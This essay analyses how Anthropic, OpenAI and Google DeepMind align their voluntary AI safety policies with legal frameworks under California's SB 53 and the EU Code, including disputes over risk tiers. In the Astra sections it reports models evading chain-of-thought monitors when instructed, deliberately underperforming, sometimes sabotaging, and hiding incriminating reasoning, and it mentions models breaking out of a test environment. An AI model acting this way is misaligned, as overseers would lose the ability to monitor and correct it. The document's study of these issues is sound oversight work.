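RSP 2.2 had two levels for this risk. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. In version 3.0 Anthropic asked instead whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy updates page that this wording was ambiguous, because it could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or only that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1 Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to meet because doubling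 the research effort does not necessarily double the results.

In version 3.4 there are two ways to cross the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace its entire staff of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate, with automated research as a plausible and substantial cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient:

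one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold improvement

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement

Progress has doubled only if a single year brings something like the 81-fold improvement.

In July, Anthropic also explicitly said that the second test would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace constant. That applies even if progress would have collapsed without the tools. Anthropic reasons that the trend could simply continue in that case, whereas it wants the threshold to catch the start of a runaway acceleration.

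The FCF uses the same threshold for Tier 2 of its sabotage and loss-of-control category. Anthropic revised that tier to match RSP 3.4 on 24 July, sixteen days after that version took effect, so a definition from the voluntary policy became part of the document that California can enforce.

An earlier update took longer to reach the FCF. Anthropic clarified in the RSP on 2 April how it would apply the threshold, and made what looks like the same clarification in the FCF on 8 June, 67 days later. The delay did not necessarily violate SB 53, whose 30-day deadline starts when a developer changes its legal framework, not its voluntary policy. But if Anthropic assessed a model during those weeks, that model may have been subject to different tests under the two frameworks.

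The extent of the difference is now hard to establish. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier texts of the FCF from the portal that hosts it, leaving the brief changelog in the current version as the only guide to them. In the entry for 2 March, six days after the RSP rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the tiers in all four risk categories to fit its "evolving threat models and capability assessments", but did not say whether it had made any tier easier or harder to reach. The public has a better record of the RSP, which nobody can enforce, because all its earlier versions are still on Anthropic's website, most of the recent ones with a marked-up copy of the changes.

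### The promise to pause

Under version 2.2 of the RSP, a sufficiently dangerous model needed ASL-3 safeguards, the third of the sets that Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed that if it found during training that a model had reached that point before the security was ready, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The pause did not depend on what competitors did, although Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones.

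Anthropic gave up that promise in version 3.0. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one company stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

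The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until its own protections are as good. If one competitor merely adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

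These conditions do not cover a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite, or a model that crosses only a weapons threshold. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but this does not commit it to pausing.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) loosened the company's promises about future models more than its treatment of existing ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a "rather negative" initial reaction to the rewrite. Its criticisms include the loss of the pause commitment and the decision to make security level 4 only a recommendation to the industry. That level, on a scale from the research organisation RAND, is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. But GovAI also found that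 Anthropic had not lowered the safeguards it already had in place. Version 3.4 supports this finding for the lower weapons threshold, where Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections.

Zhu compared versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP commitment by commitment and found 86 material changes. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 56 commitments, strengthened 4 and added 26. Its announcement made 28 of the changes clear, including the end of the commitment to pause, which it explained at length. For another 31, it indicated only the kind of commitment that had changed, and it did not identify the remaining 27. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five other revisions of the RSP, but not for this one, which is the largest.

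The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to help code the changes, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Even so, recoding a few disputed cases would not reverse the ratio of 56 to 4.

Anthropic's announcement of the FCF does not mention a pause, and SB 53 does not require one, so this is again a difference in scope between the two frameworks. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later, it publicly abandoned its best-known commitment. The law would not have prevented this even if the commitment had been in the FCF, because a developer may change its legal framework at any time as long as it publishes and justifies the change. But if the commitment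 had been in the FCF, Anthropic would have faced a penalty for breaking it before removing it.

### Does the legal framework require any safeguards?

The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has made a more serious charge. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the FCF as significantly thinner than the RSP, "defining risk tiers but attaching no binding mitigations". In Gallagher's view, this means that only Anthropic's vague commitments are legally binding, not its detailed ones. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the FCF, because it is so easy to follow.

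Gallagher quotes no passage from the FCF to support the charge, and the other public evidence is indirect, though some of it fits. Anthropic's announcement presents the tiers as a system for evaluating what models can do and lists its "approach to mitigations" separately. No changelog entry records a change to a required safeguard, even though Anthropic replaced the RSP's fixed lists of safeguards during the same period. Either the FCF never contained those lists, or it still does and is now the stricter document. The first seems more likely, because Anthropic explains in the RSP that it abandoned such lists as "overly rigid".

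The FCF does contain some firm commitments. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its promises about security audits from the RSP to the FCF. In the FCF, Anthropic also promises a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update, which is slightly more than SB 53 requires. However, neither promise limits what Anthropic may do with a dangerous model, because an audit checks whether security works and a changelog only records changes to the rules.

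The charge is therefore plausible for the tiers, but not established. A reader could settle it by checking whether, in Section 2.4 of the FCF, which contains the tiers, and in the section on mitigations, Anthropic writes that it *will* apply a particular safeguard at each tier or only that it may consider some. A legal framework can go further. The example framework that METR (2025) drafted, mainly from the EU Code, has separate sections for safety mitigations, security mitigations and evidence that they work.

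If Gallagher is right, the two documents differ in detail but do not contradict each other, since a company can promise a safeguard in one document and omit it from another without either being false. California could not fine Anthropic for removing the omitted safeguards, but the omission would not show that Anthropic's models lack them.

The contrast has also narrowed since December 2025, because the RSP now requires less. For the more dangerous weapons threshold, where a model could replace a world-leading specialist in designing new pathogens or chemical agents, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. For sabotage by AI systems, it promises to report on their abilities, their behaviour and its own monitoring. The RSP also calls for a strong argument that models will not carry out irreversible sabotage, but as a recommendation to the industry,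 which Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee.

### Security, internal models and outside review

Anthropic had begun to narrow its security promises before the rewrite. In version 2.2 of its policy, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It argued that the misuse it feared was more likely to come through a *jailbreak*, a way of tricking the model past its safeguards, than through stolen weights. In version 3.4, the company's own plan differs most from its advice to the whole industry at the upper thresholds. It recommends security of roughly RAND level 4 for the industry, while its own plan contains ASL-3-strength protections for new kinds of weapon and ambitious research projects on security for automated research.

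Anthropic removed security audits from version 3.0 of its RSP, but the FCF includes them. Zhu notes that Anthropic's announcement of the new version never connected the removal with the FCF. The two frameworks differ in scope, but someone who reads only the RSP might think Anthropic has stopped promising audits. Aligning the documents should prevent this kind of false alarm.

The two regimes also produce different information about models that Anthropic uses internally. Under the RSP, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers an internal model only if the model's risks from sabotage or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report. At a minimum, that includes any model doing large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic also promises to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model is significantly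 riskier, in these two respects, than any model it has publicly analysed.

The confidential summaries of internal risk that Anthropic sends to California can also cover dangers other than sabotage. If an unreleased model were unusually good at designing a virus but no more inclined to sabotage than its predecessors, the RSP would not require a public analysis until release, but the summary sent to California should include any assessment Anthropic had made of the catastrophic risk. This too is a difference in scope, both in which risks are covered and in who may read about them.

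Outside review of a Risk Report is compulsory in only a few cases. It is required when the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has redacted so much that an outsider could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help oversee the company, has also been able to request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must see almost the whole report. They may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details.

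These are good conditions for a review, but each time Anthropic revises the threshold for automated research, it also changes when a review is required. Separately, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed the RSP's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe. SB 53 requires developers to describe the role of outside assessors but does not require any particular review.

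### Which scale does a system card use?

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published its conclusion that its newly released model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the RSP's threshold for automating entry-level AI research. Anthropic had discussed this threshold in the system cards for Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and warned in both that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. The Opus 4.6 card therefore assesses the model against Anthropic's voluntary policy.

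Anthropic also did more than that policy required. Only a model that crossed the threshold needed a formal case that Anthropic had addressed the risks of the model pursuing harmful goals. But when Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, and it published one for Opus 4.6. A developer that exploited every doubt about its thresholds would have had no reason to do this, so it is modest evidence of sound practice at a company where Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first RSP, has described strong pressure to find that models lack dangerous capabilities.

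Opus 4.6's rating against the RSP doesn't by itself show how the model stood under the FCF. SB 53 had been in force for more than a month, so Anthropic owed California a public summary of its catastrophic risk assessments for the model. If the system card was also that summary, a reader would need to know the model's FCF tier, or at least that the tier and the RSP threshold meant the same thing in February. In its published conclusion, Anthropic mentions only the RSP threshold. It replaced that threshold two weeks later and revised the FCF's tiers six days after that. The card should have included a tier if Anthropic had promised in the FCF to report one, but Anthropic has since withdrawn the version then in force from its portal.

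## Did OpenAI follow the risk tiers in its legal framework?

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has a voluntary policy and a separate legal framework, and it rates its models on the voluntary scale. Critics have accused it of violating both. The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The second, in September, concerned three later releases for which OpenAI had published no ratings on the legal scale.

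### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a voluntary policy the company introduced in 2023. It covers three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each category has two thresholds. A model at the *High* level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by helping someone with basic training produce a known biological weapon. A model at the *Critical* level creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and even during development for a Critical one.

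Before a release, staff run automated tests and compare the results with scores set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then considers whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The panel makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides.

OpenAI also lists "Research Categories", abilities that it doesn't yet understand well enough to set thresholds for. One is *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. Another is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

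The February dispute was about one line in the policy's table of safeguards. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires strong security and protections against misuse. If the company uses the model internally on a large scale, it also requires protections against *misalignment*, the danger that the model itself takes harmful actions nobody asked for. No other High threshold has this last requirement. OpenAI includes it here because a model that is good at hacking might break through the barriers and monitoring OpenAI uses to control it.

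### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and treated it as High for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to reach the preset scores on all three of the company's cyber tests. In one test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution.

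OpenAI did not claim to have met the misalignment requirement. It wrote in the card that it had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment because it reviewed actions only after they happened. A Safeguards Report is the document in which staff argue to the Safety Advisory Group that the protections work. The company also acknowledged that it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

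The company explained its decision to go ahead in a note in the same section, saying it had "recently realized" that the wording of its policy was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in future versions.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own policy and therefore violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in the substitute tests and that the company's experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

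### Was the wording ambiguous?

The policy does use the phrase "in conjunction with", but in the column that describes the risk. In the safeguards column, large-scale internal deployment is the only condition for the misalignment protections. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, interpreted the table ten months before the dispute. It lists misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment among the consequences of High cyber capability and doesn't mention autonomy as a condition, which supports the Midas Project's reading. But the entry ends with the word "probably", which supports OpenAI's claim that the text left some doubt.

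OpenAI's reading has a reasonable basis. The risk column explains why the safeguards are needed, and much of that reason no longer applies if a model cannot act alone for long. OpenAI's table of Research Categories also lists a misalignment safeguards report as a possible response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any tracked category. That entry would add little for cyber models if their High rating already required the safeguards.

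An appendix to the policy makes the choice between the two readings matter less than either side suggested. It lists several arguments that could establish that OpenAI's misalignment safeguards are sufficient. The first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, and the appendix suggests long-range autonomy tests as evidence. So OpenAI could have met the requirement on the Midas Project's reading by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, while on OpenAI's reading the requirement would not have applied to a model that lacked it. Either way, the company needed good evidence about autonomy, and it had acknowledged that its tests were not robust.

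The evidence in the GPT-5.3-Codex card was mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a suite of multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's judgement. But OpenAI took the results on the simulated networks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", and American government testers saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found low rates of covert behaviour but greater skill at sabotage than in earlier models. It warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI made that kind of argument.

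The weakest part of OpenAI's defence is that it handled uncertainty inconsistently. It applied the safeguards when it could not rule out High cyber capability, but when it lacked reliable tests of autonomy, it relied on substitutes and expert judgement to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. It could have applied the first approach to both questions, or clarified the policy before it had a model that the clarification would exempt.

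However, most of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own system card, where the company disclosed the weak monitoring, the lack of robust tests and its interpretation of the policy. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI kept a promise, and its public documents were fairly consistent about what it had done.

### Which framework was legally binding in February?

The complaint has legal force only if the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time. OpenAI did not publish its separate legal framework until 28 May 2026, almost five months after the law took effect.

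The Preparedness Framework was almost certainly the published safety framework that SB 53 required OpenAI to have from 1 January. Nolan treated its commitments as legally binding when reporting the February dispute. In its reported reply, OpenAI disputed the meaning of the wording but not the document's legal status. If the Preparedness Framework did not count, OpenAI would have needed another published framework to avoid breaking the law from its first day. This evidence is strong but circumstantial, as it does not include a direct statement by the company.

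The policy's status since May is less clear. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law. In the legal framework, OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices and refers readers to an appendix of the older policy for details of how it makes deployment decisions. California could argue that these references keep at least part of the voluntary policy binding, but OpenAI could reply that it has named only the new document as its framework under SB 53.

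If OpenAI is right, it can no longer be penalized for breaking the disputed promise about misalignment safeguards, because the new framework has no equivalent. The change would presumably not excuse a breach in February.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the framework itself for California, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a framework that OpenAI shares with the AI Office. The version shared with the AI Office may therefore contain material that the public document lacks. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the EU Code.

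The legal framework covers less severe harms than the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's voluntary policy. The Preparedness Framework counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also covers the four risks that the EU Code names, whereas the Preparedness Framework has no category for manipulation or for loss of control as a whole.

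OpenAI defines numbered tiers for three of the four risks. It provides no table for converting them to High and Critical, so the matches below are inferences from the wording of the two documents.

| Risk and tier in the legal framework | What the tier means | Nearest level in the Preparedness Framework | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, Tier 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or technical help with known kinds of attack | None; below High | No match |
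| Cyber offence, Tier 2 | Substantial help to small organisations by removing bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks | High | Close; small organisations are a new element |
| Cyber offence, Tier 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Critical | Almost identical wording |
| CBRN, Tier 1 | Little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | None; below High | No match |
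| CBRN, Tier 2 | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | High | Almost identical wording |
| CBRN, Tier 3 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention | Critical | Almost identical wording |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of the CBRN category, but without tiers of their own | Research Category without levels | No levels to match |
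| Harmful manipulation | No tiers defined | Excluded from the policy | No match |
| Loss of control, Tier 1 | Completes complex tasks at below expert level; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations | None | No match; tier mostly exploratory |
| Loss of control, Tier 2 | Roughly equals a human expert on long tasks; can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning | Some overlap with High self-improvement and with Research Categories | Partial; tier mostly exploratory |
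| Loss of control, Tier 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion of control | Some overlap with Critical self-improvement and with Research Categories | Partial; tier mostly exploratory |

For cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 are essentially High and Critical under new names. OpenAI kept its capability definitions almost unchanged even though it lowered the threshold of harm from thousands of deaths to about 50. A model too weak to help cause thousands of deaths might still help cause 50, and OpenAI doesn't explain why the same definitions suit both thresholds.

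The framework gives no risk tier for manipulation, only the sentence "This risk tier is subject to further research". OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better defence than testing beforehand, because the danger often comes from coordinated campaigns. SB 53 has no manipulation category, so the omission is not a gap under Californian law. The EU Code requires tiers, but OpenAI may have defined them in the version it gave the AI Office.

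OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory" except for risks related to AI self-improvement. But none of the three tier descriptions mentions AI research or self-improvement, so a reader cannot tell which part of the scale is firm.

In its legal framework, OpenAI says it uses the tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable". It also says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and does not repeat that qualification there. It documents its risk assessment results in a model report, which it equates with SB 53's transparency report, and publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting". OpenAI does not explicitly promise to publish a tier for every model. It also does not attach specific safeguards to each tier, as it does for High and Critical in its voluntary policy. It promises "appropriate" safeguards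 and says it will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

### Three releases without tiers

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no risk tiers. The Midas Project was most concerned about loss of control, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

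OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Forlini that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the Frontier Governance Framework explained how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". But SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow the Frontier Governance Framework, so the document does more than explain OpenAI's practices.

Some of the missing ratings matter more than others. Forlini describes a commitment to assign every new model a tier in all four categories, with different safeguards for each tier, but what OpenAI wrote is weaker. Four categories for three models would make twelve missing ratings, but OpenAI has defined no manipulation tiers, so at most nine could have existed.

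Readers can get most of the same information about cyber offence and biological and chemical weapons from ratings under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI published evaluations under that policy for both GPT-5.6 and Astra. Leaving out the equivalent tier therefore hides little, but it is hard to excuse as impracticable, because OpenAI needed no further tests to write "Tier 3" once it had decided that a model was Critical for cybersecurity.

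OpenAI's reply is much less convincing on loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no overall rating that could substitute for the missing one. OpenAI published much relevant evidence about Astra, including tests of the model's alignment and of how well staff could monitor it, but did not disclose where it thought that evidence placed the model on its own scale.

By the definitions used earlier, the missing tiers are an omission if they are among the "results" that OpenAI promised to document in its transparency report. That is the more natural reading, because OpenAI describes the tiers as part of its risk assessment. Its best defence is the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" and its warning that most of the loss-of-control scale is exploratory. This defence would be stronger if OpenAI had stated in the system cards that it did not consider a tier practicable.

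OpenAI may have assigned tiers but recorded them only internally or in its reports to the AI Office. In that case, it failed to publish the tiers, but its risk assessments might still be sound. If it had included the tiers in a separate Californian transparency report, that report would have to be public, and OpenAI could have answered the complaint by linking to it. Instead, it pointed to its system cards and safety frameworks.

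A single decision to organise system cards around the Preparedness Framework would explain why all three releases lack tiers, so the three omissions are not independent signs of weak practice.

### Which tiers would Astra have received?

Astra is the best case for testing how much the missing tiers matter, because OpenAI published so much about it. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model on 3 September. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This closely matches Tier 3 for cyber offence, which OpenAI defined almost word for word as it had defined the Critical level. The inference that Astra belongs in Tier 3 is therefore strong.

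Astra's loss-of-control tier is harder to infer. A model in Tier 2 has roughly the impact of a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. Astra probably meets the first condition, at least in hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the model's "ability to act autonomously" as one reason for requiring safeguards on internal use. Astra therefore needed such safeguards even under the narrower reading of the policy that OpenAI had defended in February.

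The second condition concerns what OpenAI's monitors can detect. They check the model's *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before answering or acting. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to evade these monitors, the model escaped detection when it deliberately underperformed and sometimes when it carried out sabotage. OpenAI also found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

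These results come close to the wording of Tier 2, but "sometimes" is weaker than "reliably". OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The definition of Tier 1 also somewhat supports a lower rating. One of its examples is a model that "may subtly underperform when instructed", which partly describes what Astra did. The main difference is that Astra also avoided detection.

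Two passages in the Frontier Governance Framework support a Tier 2 classification. First, the tiers are based mainly on what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do. One Tier 2 example is a model that can exploit gaps in monitoring "if incentivized to do so". OpenAI's finding that Astra behaves better than Sol therefore has little bearing on the tier. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. This is good evidence that Astra is less likely to misuse its abilities, but not that it lacks them.

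In the other passage, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so for GPT-5.3-Codex on cyber risk. If it applied the same precaution to Astra, Tier 2 would be the natural choice unless unpublished tests ruled that tier out. Tier 3 seems less likely because it requires a model to outperform the best human experts on most complex projects.

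OpenAI has not published either rating. Both are inferences from its test results and definitions, and the loss-of-control rating is much less certain. They suggest that OpenAI had enough evidence to make a judgement when it released Astra, which weakens the argument that assigning a tier was impracticable. They do not prove that OpenAI secretly put Astra in Tier 2, that it broke SB 53, or that its safeguards were inadequate.

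Even a Tier 3 rating would not automatically block a release under the legal framework, because OpenAI bases the decision on the risk that remains after safeguards. For Astra, the safeguards included monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users let the model use tools. With a loss-of-control tier, readers would have known whether OpenAI thought the results on evading monitors had crossed one of its own risk thresholds, and therefore how much it was relying on these safeguards.

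### Later updates and enforcement

OpenAI revised the Astra card twice in the weeks after the Midas Project's complaint. On 22 September it corrected some health results, updated its alignment tests and added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added an appendix on its always-on agents, called dots. By 29 September, the change log recorded no addition of risk tiers, and the card did not explain their absence.

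There is also no sign that OpenAI changed the legal framework just before or after the complaint became public. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks company policies, recorded only formatting changes to the framework's web page on 10 September. This is weak evidence, because the framework is a separate PDF.

The voluntary policy was also out of date by then. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company began preparing a new version in August 2026, after the July incident and after OpenAI itself found that Astra was close to the Critical cyber threshold. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI also paused its largest planned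 run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, while it strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI did not finish the rewrite before it rated Astra. It declared the model Critical in a 1 September post, *Path to Astra*, which linked to the 2025 policy. Under that policy, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The post also discussed the safeguards required for Critical capabilities, so OpenAI may have met this condition. But the framework doesn't contain a Critical standard, so outsiders have to look for one in a blog post.

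This had not changed by the end of the month. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI set out early guidelines for documenting the safety of training runs and wrote that it was still working on a framework to codify them. In November it described its safeguards again, from research to public release, in another post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI can describe new safeguards faster in posts than by revising a framework, but outsiders then have more difficulty telling which descriptions are commitments and whether SB 53 obliges the company to keep them.

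As far as the public record shows, California has not penalised OpenAI over either complaint. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, so its silence is poor evidence that it found nothing wrong.

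## Does a single safety framework avoid the gaps?

Google has one safety framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI each have two. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, published the first version in May 2024. By July 2026, the lab's *Frontier safety* page showed three revisions, the latest being version 3.1 from 17 April. A single framework gives each model one rating instead of two that may differ. But it doesn't ensure that Google runs the promised tests or publishes the results on time, and in February 2026 critics accused the company of failing to do so.

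### How Google's framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment. Each area has at least one capability threshold. The main kind is the *Critical Capability Level* (CCL), the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the most demanding CCL if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost.

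In version 3.1, Google added *Tracked Capability Levels* (TCLs) for harm that is "significant" but not severe. There are only two, one for CBRN weapons and one for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google cannot rule out them significantly undermining human control.

Before a new model's first general release, Google runs "early warning evaluations" and compares the results with an *alert threshold* set slightly below each CCL. If a model crosses an alert threshold, Google studies it more closely. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, crossed the one for cyberattacks, but after more tests Google concluded that the model had not reached the CCL. If a model does reach a CCL, Google must add safeguards, assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, which is an argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before Google releases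 the model or, for the AI research levels, uses it internally in high-risk ways.

Google has wide discretion in that final judgement. It can consider other companies' models, reasoning that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public with weaker safeguards. It can also accept less security than it recommends if its protections match those of other developers with similar models.

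### One text for California and Brussels

Google evidently wrote version 3.1 of the framework with SB 53 and the EU Code in mind, though it names neither. The four areas closely follow the Code's four compulsory risks, and terms such as "post-market monitoring" come from European product law. The passages on internal use, internal governance and a yearly review match topics that SB 53 requires. A GovAI researcher, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, saw no sign of a separate compliance document and tentatively welcomed this.

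METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows in more detail how one text can serve both regimes. It sets two versions of the framework side by side. METR based the August version mainly on the EU Code. The November version largely keeps the Code's structure and adds California's requirements, with a key that shows which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither. The additions include a section on reports about internal use and a changelog, neither of which conflicts with the Code.

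METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the rules and contains placeholders for developers to fill in. It shows that the two sets of requirements fit together, but a company may not be able to adopt the text as it stands. The example is more specific than Google's framework in places. In the August version, a model reaches one cyber tier if it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The developer must have strong security before it develops such a model, and must check users' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. Google publishes no comparable number for its cyber CCL. METR's example also has a section for estimating when the developer will reach higher tiers. Google's public text has no such section, though Google may have sent the AI Office a fuller version.

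The main benefit of a single framework is that it cannot be inconsistent with a second one, as Anthropic's two frameworks apparently were for 67 days in spring 2026. A reader of a Google model card also knows which scale a rating belongs to. Google's single framework is almost certainly its framework under SB 53 too. If so, California can enforce all of the firm promises in it, not only those Google might have put in a separate legal document.

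The drawback of a single framework is that one set of definitions has to fit laws that define harm differently. Google gives no figures for "severe" or "significant" harm, and the GovAI researcher criticises the framework for not explaining how they differ in practice. If Google sets the bar for "severe" as high as OpenAI does in its voluntary policy, smaller catastrophes would be covered by the TCLs, but Google has no TCL for cyberattacks. A model that could carry out a cyberattack on its own, causing $2 billion in damage, might pose a catastrophic risk under Californian law, where the threshold for damage is $1 billion, without reaching any level in Google's framework.

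Google also promises little about reporting. It "aims" to share information with governments if a model has reached a CCL and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The framework contains no commitment to publish test results for each model, whereas OpenAI at least says in its legal framework that it documents its results in a model report. SB 53 and the Code require reports from Google anyway, but a reader who finds a result missing from a Google model card has to rely on the law rather than Google's own promises to show that it should be there.

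### The Deep Think update

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer on a problem and explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google released "a major upgrade" to the mode on 12 February 2026 (*Gemini 3 Deep Think*). The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, but Google published no safety results with the upgrade.

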